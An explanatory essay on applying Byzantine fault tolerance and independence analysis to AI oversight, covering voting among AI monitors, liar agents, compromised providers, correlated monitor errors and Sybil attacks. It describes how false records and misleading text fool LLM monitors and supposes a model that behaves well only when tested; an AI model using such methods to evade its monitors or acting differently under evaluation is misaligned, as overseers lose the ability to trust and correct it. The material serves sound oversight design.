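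*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol for networks like the internet, where delays are unpredictable. One member, the primary, gives each request a number and sends it to the others. The members tell each other which request they received under that number, and each waits until 2f + 1 of them, including itself, report the same one. Another round of messages ensures that the decision survives if the group replaces the primary. The members carry out the request only after that round, and whoever made it waits for f + 1 identical answers. If a request stalls for too long, the members choose a new primary.

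With at most f faulty members, this protocol never produces contradictory decisions, however late the messages are. But it makes progress only if message delays eventually stay within limits. A member who hears nothing from a colleague can't tell whether the colleague is dishonest, offline or just slow. Members still have to wait for enough replies, because otherwise two parts of the group could go ahead with different decisions.

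Some earlier systems expelled members who seemed to have failed. An attacker could exploit this by delaying honest members' messages until the others expelled them. Delaying messages is usually easier than taking control of a member.

Waiting is usually tolerable in a release decision, since a delayed approval wrongly blocks the release only until the missing messages arrive. Waiting is much more dangerous when someone needs to stop an AI system, because an attacker who can delay messages could also delay the stop.

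### Agreement among AI models

In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025), deVadoss and Artzt propose using 3f + 1 AI modules instead of one, so that the system can tolerate f faulty modules. Tolerating one faulty module takes four modules and roughly four times as much computation. All the modules receive the same input, and the system acts only when a quorum agrees. The modules run in isolation, so a faulty one can affect the result only through its vote, and a supervisor can restart a module that the others keep outvoting. Ideally, the modules differ in design and training data so that they don't share flaws.

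The proposal includes no experiment, and its example of five modules with one faulty does not specify whether three or four must agree. The overlap calculation shows that four must.

Their example of a self-driving car also shows that outvoting a minority can be unsafe. Four modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, one identifies it as a person, and the car drives on. If the lone module is right, the vote causes an accident by overriding a correct warning. Braking for a bag does little harm by comparison, so one vote to brake should probably be enough at low speed on an empty road. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that designers may need different thresholds for different errors, and that modules with the same wrong goal could agree on a bad decision.

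*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether AI models can carry out an agreement procedure by talking to each other. Groups of language-model agents tried to agree on a number between 0 and 50, with no reason to prefer any particular number. In each round, they sent everyone a proposal with a justification, then voted on whether to stop. A game ended when two-thirds voted to stop or after 50 rounds. It counted as a success if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

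Only 41.6% of the 600 games with no liars succeeded. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded 67.4% of the time, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, 15.8%. Merely warning the larger model that there might be liars reduced its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

When the researchers added liars to a group of eight honest agents, the group succeeded even less often. The liars mostly prevented agreement and seldom led the group to a wrong number. In oversight, that would mean wrongly blocking more often than wrongly approving. The liars had to send everyone the same message, so the experiment did not test telling different agents different things, which is the attack that makes the generals' problem so hard. It also used two small models from one family, so it is weak evidence about today's strongest models.

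Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found a simple defense against liars in a similar game. They added liars to a group of fifteen honest agents run by a small Llama model. Before each agent saw the other agents' numbers, an ordinary program removed the highest few and the lowest few. With the program set for six liars, the agents agreed in all ten trials with no liars, and in all ten with two and with four. Without the program, they agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of trials, respectively.

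The liars in this experiment pushed towards extreme numbers, which the filter removes. A subtler liar could avoid the filter by choosing numbers within the honest range. Still, the result suggests that AI overseers should supply verdicts and leave the counting to a fixed program.

### Preventing bad decisions or detecting them

Full Byzantine fault tolerance can add a lot of overhead. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) measured this overhead for SAGA, a system that controls which AI agents may contact each other. SAGA relies on a central provider to register agents and their owners and to enforce the owners' rules. The researchers carried out 16 attacks that a compromised provider could make. For example, the provider could tell an owner that it had shut out a dangerous agent while leaving the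 agent's access in place.

They then compared three defences. Replication spreads the provider's work across at least 3f + 1 copies that must agree on each operation. Monitoring compares the requests that reach the provider with the changes in its database. Auditing sends test requests with known correct answers, such as asking for contact between two agents whose rules forbid it.

With replication, the system handled about 1% as many of the most common requests per minute as the original system did, compared with about 95% with monitoring and 85% with auditing. In a deployment across several continents, the provider's part of setting up contact between two agents took 0.32 seconds in the original system, up to 0.34 with monitoring or auditing, and 2.45 with replication. Even with replication, this was shorter than the 8 to 34 seconds the agents spent thinking per task. A mixed system, with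 replication for a tenth of the registry and monitoring for the rest, averaged 0.63 seconds.

By contrast, Castro and Liskov's replicated file service was only 3% slower than an ordinary one. The slowdown evidently depends heavily on the software and the workload. Even so, according to MIT, Byzantine fault tolerance is not widely used, and operators mostly try to prevent or detect break-ins instead.

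Monitoring and auditing use fewer resources because they find a bad decision only after it happens. In the experiment, monitoring caught every attack after a short delay. Auditing is slower. If a provider misbehaves on 30% of requests and an auditor makes three useful checks every 15 seconds, the researchers' formula gives an average of about 23 seconds before the first detection. Auditing also fails if the provider can recognise the auditor and behave well only during its checks. Monitoring needs logs that an attacker can't alter.

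Detection is therefore good enough when someone can undo the harm, for example by restoring an agent's wrongly blocked access. Replication is more useful when the harm can't be undone, most clearly when a company decides whether to release a model's weights. A company makes such decisions only a few times a year, so replication's low throughput hardly matters.

None of the three defences stops a compromised provider from leaking what it knows. Replication may even make leaks more likely, since each extra copy holds the same private data.

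### Auditors who invent their results

A dishonest overseer can also falsify a measurement. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies auditors who jointly test whether an AI model treats two groups of people equally. Each auditor has private test cases, such as a hospital's patient records, and shares only the counts of positive and negative decisions for each group. The model passes if its rates of positive decisions for the two groups differ by at most five percentage points.

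Simply adding up the counts is accurate when every auditor is honest, but it is easy to manipulate. In tests on a dataset of biographies with twenty honest auditors, one dishonest auditor made a slightly unfair model pass every time and a moderately unfair model pass 40% of the time. Two dishonest auditors made even a very unfair model pass every time.

A common defence is to use the median or to drop extreme reports. This helped, but it also reduced the influence of honest auditors whose test cases were unusual. The researchers instead compared each auditor's new reports with that auditor's earlier ones, and gave less weight to reports that didn't fit. An honest auditor who keeps drawing from the same cases should get fairly steady results, while a liar who is trying to cancel out everyone else's findings has to keep adjusting their reports.

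Across all runs with between one and nineteen dishonest auditors, unfair models passed 97% of the time without a defence, 24% with the median and 3% with the new method. With nineteen, 49% of the auditors were dishonest, far more than the third that the generals could tolerate. This doesn't contradict the 3f + 1 bound, because the auditors sign their reports, work in timed rounds and pass on each other's reports unchanged. The dishonest auditors also don't collude.

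The method has some gaps. A liar who invented a steady false record from the start would look consistent, and the experiments tested only liars who adjusted their reports every round. Biswas and colleagues argue that a steady liar would be less able to cancel out the honest results. The experiments also relied on one party, such as a regulator, to take the median of all the auditors' final estimates, so that party must be trusted too.

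### Where the analogy holds

Byzantine fault tolerance depends on a fixed list of members, a known limit on how many are faulty, and a right answer that honest members can check. Overseers of AI systems only partly meet these conditions.

| Condition | Human overseers | Institutional overseers | AI overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of members | Usually met, since named people vote | Usually met, if a law or contract names them | Met only if the operator also fixes the version of each model and its instructions |
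| Known limit on faults | A guess, more believable if the overseers have separate employers and passwords | Doubtful if several depend on one developer for money or access | Doubtful, since one malicious text may compromise many copies of a model |
| Checkable right answer | Met for facts, such as whether a test took place, but not for whether a risk is acceptable | The same | Met for narrow checks, such as whether a payment matches an invoice |

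The membership list is the easiest condition to meet, as long as no single party can add fake members. AI overseers are a special case because a supplier can replace the model without changing its name, and the new version may be easier to fool.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes further and concludes that the classical guarantees don't apply to networks of language-model agents, because such agents behave unpredictably and the number of compromised agents can grow as an attack spreads. The second reason seems stronger. Unpredictability is a problem for Castro and Liskov's protocol, which needs members to always give the same output for the same input so that every copy stays identical. But a gateway that counts verdicts only needs honest overseers to reach the right verdict. It also needs an upper limit on how many overseers are compromised,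 and that limit has to remain true during an attack.

That limit cannot be calculated. Castro and Liskov assume that members fail independently, and they advise giving each one different software, a different administrator and a different password. The five reviewers don't meet this standard because the safety team and the board committee both belong to the company. If its leaders decided to deceive the outsiders, both might become dishonest at once. Five reviewers can tolerate two dishonest members only with a trusted gateway, and the company is the natural gateway because it hands out the model and collects the votes. Without a gateway, the decision would need seven reviewers and five approvals. It may be easier to have the government institute distribute the model's fingerprint and count the signed verdicts.

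The condition about right answers is the hardest to meet. Lamport and colleagues wanted to prevent a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to define a bad plan. They reasoned that traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice could be called bad. This reasoning doesn't carry over to AI, because honest reviewers may be evenly divided about a dangerous model when the evidence is poor.

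Reviewers can verify some findings, however, without trusting the person who reported them. If a reviewer has a repeatable test in which the model gives working instructions for a weapon, the others can run it themselves. Zanolini's model requires only one honest overseer for checks like this. No single test can show that a model is safe. Reviewers should therefore have to attach their evidence when they refuse a release, and if others can reproduce it, the release should stop regardless of how many reviewers approved it.

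## Keeping overseers from failing together

With five reviewers who each err 10% of the time, a 4-of-5 rule lets through only 0.05% of dangerous models, but that figure assumes they err independently. Suppose instead that on half of all models the five think alike, so they are all right or all wrong, and on the other half they err independently. Each reviewer still errs 10% of the time, but the same rule now lets through 5% of dangerous models, about a hundred times as many.

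| Approvals required | Wrong approvals, independent errors | Wrong approvals, half shared | Wrong blocks, independent errors | Wrong blocks, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 5.4% | 0.86% | 5.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% | 25% |

Requiring more votes hardly helps when all five reviewers share a mistake, because the mistake still gets five votes. Moving from three approvals to five cuts wrong approvals only from 5.4% to 5.0%, while wrong blocks rise from 5.4% to 25%. Overseers who go wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce have correlated failures.

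### The effective number of overseers

A standard formula from statistics converts a group of overseers with correlated errors into the number of independent overseers that would be worth as much:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of overseers, and r is the correlation between two overseers' errors, averaged over all pairs. The value of r is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same cases. In the example above, r is 0.5.

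The formula comes from averaging the risk scores that overseers give a model. Suppose each score has a random error with variance v. If the errors are independent, the average of n scores has an error variance of v/n. If each pair of errors has a positive correlation r, the variance is larger, at v × (1 + (n − 1) × r)/n. Setting this equal to v/m and solving for m gives the effective number of overseers.

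| Average correlation | 3 overseers | 5 overseers | 50 overseers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 50 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The effective number of overseers never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation between them, no matter how many there are. At a correlation of 0.5, five overseers are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and fifty are equivalent to just under 2. At a correlation of 0.25, five overseers are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, which is more than any number of overseers can reach at 0.5.

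The formula is a good warning but a poor safety guarantee, because it describes the average of many scores, not the chance that enough overseers fail at once to pass something dangerous. He and Yu point out that two groups can have the same individual error rates and the same correlations between pairs, yet differ greatly in how often many members fail together. Suppose that out of every 100 dangerous models, five reviewers all wrongly approve the same one, and each also wrongly approves another nine that the other four catch. Each reviewer then errs on 10% of dangerous models, and any two err together on 1%, exactly as often as if they were independent. The correlation is therefore zero, and the formula counts five full overseers. But all five wrongly approve 1% of dangerous models, a thousand times more than if they were independent.

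An average correlation can also hide a group of overseers that fail together. Three copies of one monitor and two unrelated monitors have an average correlation of 0.3, so they count as 2.3 independent overseers. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the three copies can approve anything by themselves.

### Programs written separately that failed together

Aircraft makers and railways have long tried to keep software failures independent by having separate teams write the same program. In N-version programming, the teams work from one specification, all their programs run at once, and the system uses the majority output. This is much more reliable than a single program if the programs fail independently.

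Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, where it ran on a million more.

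Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, that would have happened on about 126. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from the two universities still failed on the same inputs. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If testing does have this effect, screening overseers with a standard test could make the errors of those who pass more alike.

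Some advocates of the method criticised the result, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work. The original paper is fairly modest, since it covers one small program and rejects the assumption that versions fail independently, but not the use of several versions.

A repetition with AI programmers supports both halves of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when 115 such inputs would be expected if they failed independently. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the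 210 pairs they form, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many had made the same geometrical mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Even so, majority voting helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Most of that improvement probably came from outvoting one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures were more than half of the total. The worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting could correct a mistake that only one program in a group made, but not one that two of them shared.

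*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) also found a limited benefit, in a broader test with twelve language models, 224 programming problems and five programming languages. Taking the majority result of five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs in a group came from one model, they achieved under 30% of that gain. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

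Independence is harder to measure when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. If two monitors each miss one attack in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same attack once in 100 million. Nobody can run enough realistic attacks to check that. A developer who multiplies two small error rates is therefore usually assuming independence without having measured it.

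### Language models that share mistakes

Companies that use AI models to check other AI models often choose a checker from a different developer. The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), suggests that this helps, but less than one might hope. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on another.

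When two models both got a question on the smaller leaderboard wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions have more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

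Kim and colleagues found that models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. The models a company would most like to use as checkers are therefore the most likely to miss the same problems.

These percentages can't be used directly in the formula for the effective number. They measure how often two wrong models pick the same wrong answer, while a vote to approve or refuse depends only on whether the models are wrong about the same case. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting and two models could both pick them without having much in common.

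Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a stricter measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance, given each model's accuracy, and divide by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

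(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 0 for models that agree only as often as independent ones would, and higher for models that make similar mistakes. Across 130 models, it was higher for more capable models. The researchers compared only models from different developers, so the trend doesn't come from companies releasing several versions of one model.

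They also tested whether similarity biases how models judge each other. Nine models marked 39 other models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

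All of these models date from early 2025 or before. Nobody yet knows how to test whether similarity itself causes the favouritism, because that would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

### Counting causes instead of votes

When AI agents vote on an action, the voting system can check that each voter is genuine, that nobody voted twice and that enough of them approved. In July 2026, He and Yu proved that a quorum can pass all these checks and still certify something false. In their example, an operator asks for permission to let a software account change a live system that it could previously only read. Several AI validators receive the same request and evidence. Each votes once, and enough of them approve, but the change breaches a barrier meant to keep two parts of the system apart.

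Any set of votes that the system would accept could have come from a safe request that the validators judged correctly or from a dangerous one that they all misjudged in the same way. A rule based only on votes gives the same result in both cases. Something besides the votes has to connect the decision to the facts, such as a program that can check the answer, separate evidence, or a measured limit on how many validators err together.

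He and Yu also prove that a shared flaw sets a minimum error rate. If a flaw would make enough validators approve the same dangerous action, wrong approvals happen at least as often as the flaw takes effect. Adding copies of the same validator can't lower that minimum. This is why wrong approvals by the five reviewers never fall below 5% when they think alike on half of all models.

Two months later, He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, proposed measuring the problem by counting the smallest number of root causes that could corrupt a winning coalition, meaning a set of overseers whose approval is enough to pass a decision. Suppose approval requires three of five reviewers, and three of them read the same out-of-date data. That data alone can corrupt a winning coalition, so the number is 1. If each reviewer had separate data, the number would be 3.

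If k approvals are enough and no single cause can mislead more than s overseers, the number of causes needed to produce a wrong approval is between k/s, rounded up, and k. For example, if four of five overseers must approve and no cause can mislead more than two of them, a wrong approval takes between two and four causes.

Adding voters without requiring more approvals can never raise the smallest number of separate faults that could mislead a winning coalition, because every coalition that could win before can still win. Even with a thousand voters, one fault may be enough. Learning more about the overseers can't raise the number either, but it can lower it. If two reviewers get their data from different services, misleading both seems to take two separate faults, but if both services turn out to read from one database, a single fault there is enough.

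He and Yu ran a simulation in which three reviewers decide by majority and a fault corrupts some of their evidence. When all three shared the faulty evidence, copies of one model approved 97.3% of unsafe changes, and three different models approved 96.8%. When the three copies had separate evidence, they approved 6.7%. These figures illustrate the theory but are not evidence about real models, because the simulated reviewers were random draws with preset error rates. He and Yu also left out of that comparison any flaws that copies of one model would share. They wrote a 120-task test for real models but report no results from it.

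The measure also does not account for how likely each cause is. Three data feeds that often fail may be worse than one that almost never does. The measure is most useful for finding arrangements in which the number is 1.

### Two thefts with one root cause

Cryptocurrency systems have used shared approval for years, and thieves have repeatedly attacked them. The Ronin bridge, which moved money between the online game Axie Infinity and the Ethereum network, had nine validators and needed five of them to approve a withdrawal. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine. Another belonged to Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's users. In November 2021, when the network was very busy, Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf. That arrangement ended a month later, but nobody revoked the permission.

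In March 2022, attackers who had broken into Sky Mavis's systems used its four keys and the leftover permission to approve two withdrawals. They took about $620 million, and nobody noticed for six days. The system was supposed to require a thief to compromise five validators, but breaking into one company was enough.

Sky Mavis then raised the requirement from five approvals to eight. A thief with the same access would have needed three more validators. Adding ten validators while still requiring five approvals would have achieved nothing, as He and Yu's proof implies.

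Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, required several people to approve transfers from its main store of ether. Attackers compromised the outside wallet software that prepared transactions and displayed them to these signers. In February 2025, the software showed the signers the routine transfer they expected, but the transaction they approved gave the attackers control of the wallet. The attackers took about $1.5 billion.

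The Bybit signers were different people with different keys, so in that respect they were more independent than the Ronin validators. But they all relied on the same display to see what they were signing. A fourth or fifth signer using that display would probably have approved too. One signer who checked the transaction with unrelated software could have stopped the theft.

### Requiring separate sources of evidence

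Zanolini turned this idea into an approval rule for AI monitors and tested it in October 2026. The designer lists the sets of monitors that someone could mislead together, instead of assuming that any f monitors might fail. The rule should refuse anything that only one such set has approved.

The test used invented payments to suppliers. Each monitor compared a proposed payment with one of three sources: the supplier's invoice, the company's own record of the supplier, or the supplier's website. There were twelve monitors, one for each combination of four small language models and three sources. Zanolini then tried to deceive them with false records and with misleading text.

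A false record led all four models to approve fraudulent payments, but only in the monitors that read that record. Misleading text seldom got a fraudulent payment approved, but it often made monitors refuse correct payments. It worked on the more susceptible models whichever source they were reading, and the most effective texts misled eight to ten of the twelve monitors.

Counting votes can't prevent both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. A false invoice can produce four wrong approvals, so a safe rule must require at least five. But if misleading text makes ten monitors refuse a correct payment, only two are left to approve it. Zanolini's rule instead requires approvals from monitors that read at least two different sources. Two approvals are enough if one monitor read the invoice and the other read the company's record, but four approvals based on the invoice alone are not.

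Zanolini set the main predictions and pass marks before the confirming experiment. The two-source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best counting rule, which gave more weight to monitors with a better record, blocked 7.4%, and a simple majority blocked 57%. The two-source rule and the best counting rule each let through about 0.1% of frauds.

Part of this result follows from the design, since a false record could reach only the monitors that read it. The more informative finding is that using different models as monitors gave no protection against a false record. Using stronger models didn't help either. In a later test with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, a false record misled every monitor that relied on it, although misleading text almost never worked on these models. A capable model can ignore a suspicious instruction, but it can't tell that a convincing record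 is false without something to compare it with.

The experiment also casts doubt on choosing diverse overseers by comparing their ordinary mistakes. In the confirming test, whether two monitors read the same source was a good predictor of how often they failed together under attack, but how often they erred together on normal payments was not. A company that picks overseers by comparing their benchmark errors, as Kim and colleagues did, could therefore still end up with overseers that fail together under attack.

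### A worst case that no voting rule survived

One of Zanolini's main predictions failed. A rule for combining monitors can be both safe and usable only if the monitors that remain reliable after the worst misleading text do not all depend on one source. In the confirming experiment, one text left only two of the twelve monitors reliably approving correct payments, and both read the invoice. Any rule that accepted approval from those two alone could let through a fraud backed by a false invoice, and any rule that refused it could let the text block correct payments.

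Adding a simple program solved the problem for every attack in the experiment. The program compares a payment's account number, amount and other fields with the company's record. It doesn't interpret text, so persuasive text can't change its result. After the most damaging text, the remaining approvals came from two sources again. With the program included, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments and the best counting rule blocked 5.8%.

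In an ordinary vote, the program would be one of thirteen voters, and misled language models could outvote it. Under the two-source rule, its approval counts because it supplies a separate source. But a false entry in the company's record would mislead it, and it can't judge a contract clause or detect that an otherwise correct invoice is a duplicate.

Keeping the monitors from seeing the agent's explanation of the payment also worked well, eliminating almost all the wrong blocks caused by misleading text. Anthropic takes the same precaution with Claude Code's classifier.

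False alarms do much more damage when every source must approve a payment. Opus refused 30% of correct payments when the invoice merely looked as if someone had tampered with it. Suppose two of the three sources looked suspicious, their readers each independently refused 30% of correct payments, and the third reader always approved. The two-source rule would let 91% of correct payments through, while a rule requiring all three would let through 49%.

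Two sources are the minimum, and the rule can still fail. An attacker who corrupts both defeats it, and two records copied from one database are really one source. A single careless approval can also complete a fraud that already has a false record behind it. Requiring two approvals from outside the affected source eliminated such cases in the experiment, but it blocked 13% of correct payments. Zanolini tested the rule only on a question of fact, not on a judgement such as whether to release a model.

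### When a different overseer is a worse one

Replacing similar overseers with different ones may mean accepting less accurate ones. Suppose a company uses three monitors that each err 10% of the time. Their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because the monitors always give the same answer on half of all cases and err independently on the rest. Their majority vote is wrong 6.4% of the time. With three independent monitors that each err 20% of the time, the majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time, so switching to them would increase errors. The independent monitors do better only if each errs less than about 15% of the time.

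This is a difficulty for AI oversight because Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that the most accurate models tend to be the most alike. Nogueira and colleagues note that software programs that fail fairly independently can still be unreliable as a group if each is weak.

The choice is easier when the weaker overseer is responsible for a specific task it does well. The payment-checking program is far less capable than a language model, but it is excellent at comparing account numbers. A company can let it block any payment whose account number doesn't match, without giving it equal weight in other decisions. A small specialist laboratory might be a poor judge of a model's overall risk but still be the best judge of whether the model's chemistry answers would work.

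### Recounting the five reviewers

A designer can check for shared failures by first listing what each overseer depends on, including data, models, tools and other people's reports. The designer then counts overseers as one if a single cause could mislead them all, and works out the fewest causes that could produce enough approvals.

For the five-reviewer release decision, the list might start like this:

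| Possible cause of error | Reviewers it could mislead | Votes affected |
|---|---|---|
| The safety team misreads a test result | Safety team, board committee | 2 |
| Company staff answer the questionnaire wrongly | Second outside evaluator, board committee | 2 |
| The first outside evaluator's weapons test is too easy | First outside evaluator, board committee | 2 |
| The government institute's classified test is too easy | Government institute | 1 |
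| The company sends outsiders a different version from the one it will release | Both outside evaluators, government institute, board committee | 4 |
| The model behaves well only when someone is testing it | All five | 5 |

Under a 4-of-5 rule, either of the last two causes could by itself produce enough mistaken votes to decide the outcome, so having five reviewers doesn't protect against them. Requiring unanimity would help if the other reviewers tested the wrong version and the safety team tested the right one, but not if the model behaves well only during tests.

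Both problems need better evidence rather than more votes. Signed fingerprints would expose a substituted version. To catch a model that behaves differently when tested, at least one reviewer needs evidence from outside the tests. The safety team could let an outside evaluator examine its existing records of incidents inside the company, along with logs of the model's ordinary use. The company could then require approvals to rest on both test results and those records, much as Zanolini requires two sources for a payment.

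If these measures work, four wrong approvals would require at least three of the remaining causes. For example, the safety team could misread a result and so mislead the board, while each outside evaluator makes a separate mistake.

The board committee still adds less than an independent reviewer would. If it always votes with the safety team, and the other four reviewers each err independently 10% of the time, the 4-of-5 rule lets through 0.28% of dangerous models and blocks 12.5% of safe ones. If the board had no vote and three of the other four reviewers had to approve, 0.37% of dangerous models would get through, but only 5.2% of safe ones would be blocked. The board could still have the power to demand more evidence, or it could justify a separate vote by hiring its own technical adviser to examine the raw test results.

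The recount gives an upper limit, because an unlisted dependency can only reduce the number of causes needed. It also goes out of date, for example when a reviewer switches to the same AI model as another reviewer, or starts taking data from the company instead of collecting its own. Access can also outlast the reason for granting it, as the permission at Ronin did, so the company should recount before each release and check which permissions still work.

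## Deciding who counts as a separate party

All the voting rules above assume that each vote belongs to a different party. That is easy to check when five well-known organisations review a model, but much harder when overseers join over the internet or are AI agents that anyone can start in seconds. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to gain many votes or voices.

Suppose seven honest laboratories keep a shared list of AI tools that are safe to install. Anyone can join the group, and a tool goes on the list once more than two-thirds of the members approve it. An attacker starts joining under invented names.

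| Invented members | Group size | Approvals needed | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 7 | Neither block nor approve a tool alone |
| 4 | 11 | 8 | Block every tool |
| 8 | 15 | 11 | Also win any vote that needs only a simple majority |
| 15 | 22 | 15 | Put any tool on the list |

The fourth invented member breaks the 3f + 1 bound, because a group needs 13 members to tolerate four dishonest ones, and this group has 11. The seven honest members can no longer reach the required eight approvals by themselves. If the group lowered the requirement to seven, the four invented members could pass one decision with three of the honest members and a contradictory one with three others.

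### Why strangers can't prove they are separate

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur considered how a member of a network can tell whether two strangers are different parties. The member can ask a trusted authority, test the strangers directly, or rely on the word of other members. Douceur argued that without the authority, one party can nearly always pose as many.

Two strangers can directly prove that they are separate only by doing something together that one party could not do alone. For example, the group could give each applicant a computing puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop an hour. But an attacker with the computing power of 1,000 laptops can solve 1,000 puzzles in that hour and gain a membership for each. A harder puzzle doesn't help, because it also shuts out the honest applicant with one laptop.

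The tests also have to happen at the same time. If applicants can take them on different days, someone with a single laptop can pass under a new name each day.

Relying on members to vouch for applicants has similar problems. If two members are enough to admit someone, an attacker who controls two memberships can vouch for any number of invented applicants. An attacker with no memberships and only one laptop can also succeed if members test applicants at different times. With seven honest members, for example, the attacker can appear under one name to the first two, another to the next two and a third to the two after that, so that each name has two members vouching for it.

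Three conditions would together prevent the attack. All parties would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test all applicants at the same time, and the number of vouchers required would have to exceed the number of dishonest parties in the whole system. Douceur thinks no large network can meet these conditions. Computing power varies enormously between parties, members come and go, and a larger network probably has more dishonest parties.

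The argument applies to strangers who know each other only through messages. Five reviewers who meet in one room have shown that they are five people, though they may all work for the same company.

Some groups depend on an authority without noticing. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that told computers apart partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that allocates those addresses. A planned change to the address system, made for privacy reasons, would have made this method less reliable. Similarly, an AI company that accepts any evaluator with a university email address relies on every university to control who gets one.

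### What each defence costs

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reviewed 90 papers and found no general solution. The most common proposal was to test applicants' resources, a method Douceur had already shown to be inadequate in practice. The main defences all have drawbacks, and each can fail.

| Defence | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Certified identity: an authority gives each party one credential | Someone must check every applicant and cancel old credentials | One owner registers several companies, or someone bribes or hacks the authority |
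| Fee or deposit for each vote | Keeps out honest members with little money | A rich attacker pays |
| Proof of personhood: one credential for each living person | Identity checks, with a loss of privacy | An attacker hires people or buys their credentials |
| Vouching by existing members | Slow, and unfair to newcomers without contacts | A few dishonest or deceived members admit any number of false ones |
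| Closed list of named members | Useful newcomers have to wait | Whoever edits the list can decide the vote |

A fee is a poor defence when the attacker is richer than the honest members. At $10,000 a vote, an attacker would pay $80,000 for the eight invented members needed to outvote seven honest ones. A large AI company could easily afford that, while a university laboratory might struggle to pay for its single vote. A refundable deposit is easier on honest members, but it deters cheating only if somebody is likely to catch the cheat. The group could also give members votes in proportion to their deposits. An attacker would then gain nothing by splitting a deposit among eight names, but the richest party would have the most votes, and in AI oversight that would often be the developer.

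For AI agents, Reid and colleagues suggest combining proof of personhood with a record that ties each agent to the person responsible for it. Others could then count ten agents belonging to one person as one party. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly one person for every 88 agents. If each agent had a vote, simply running 88 of them would become an attack.

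No widely trusted organisation issues such credentials for agents yet. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by automatically issuing free security certificates. Cancelling a credential is also difficult when no central provider maintains contact with everyone who might check it. Existing systems work around this by making credentials expire quickly, which doesn't suit agents that run for months.

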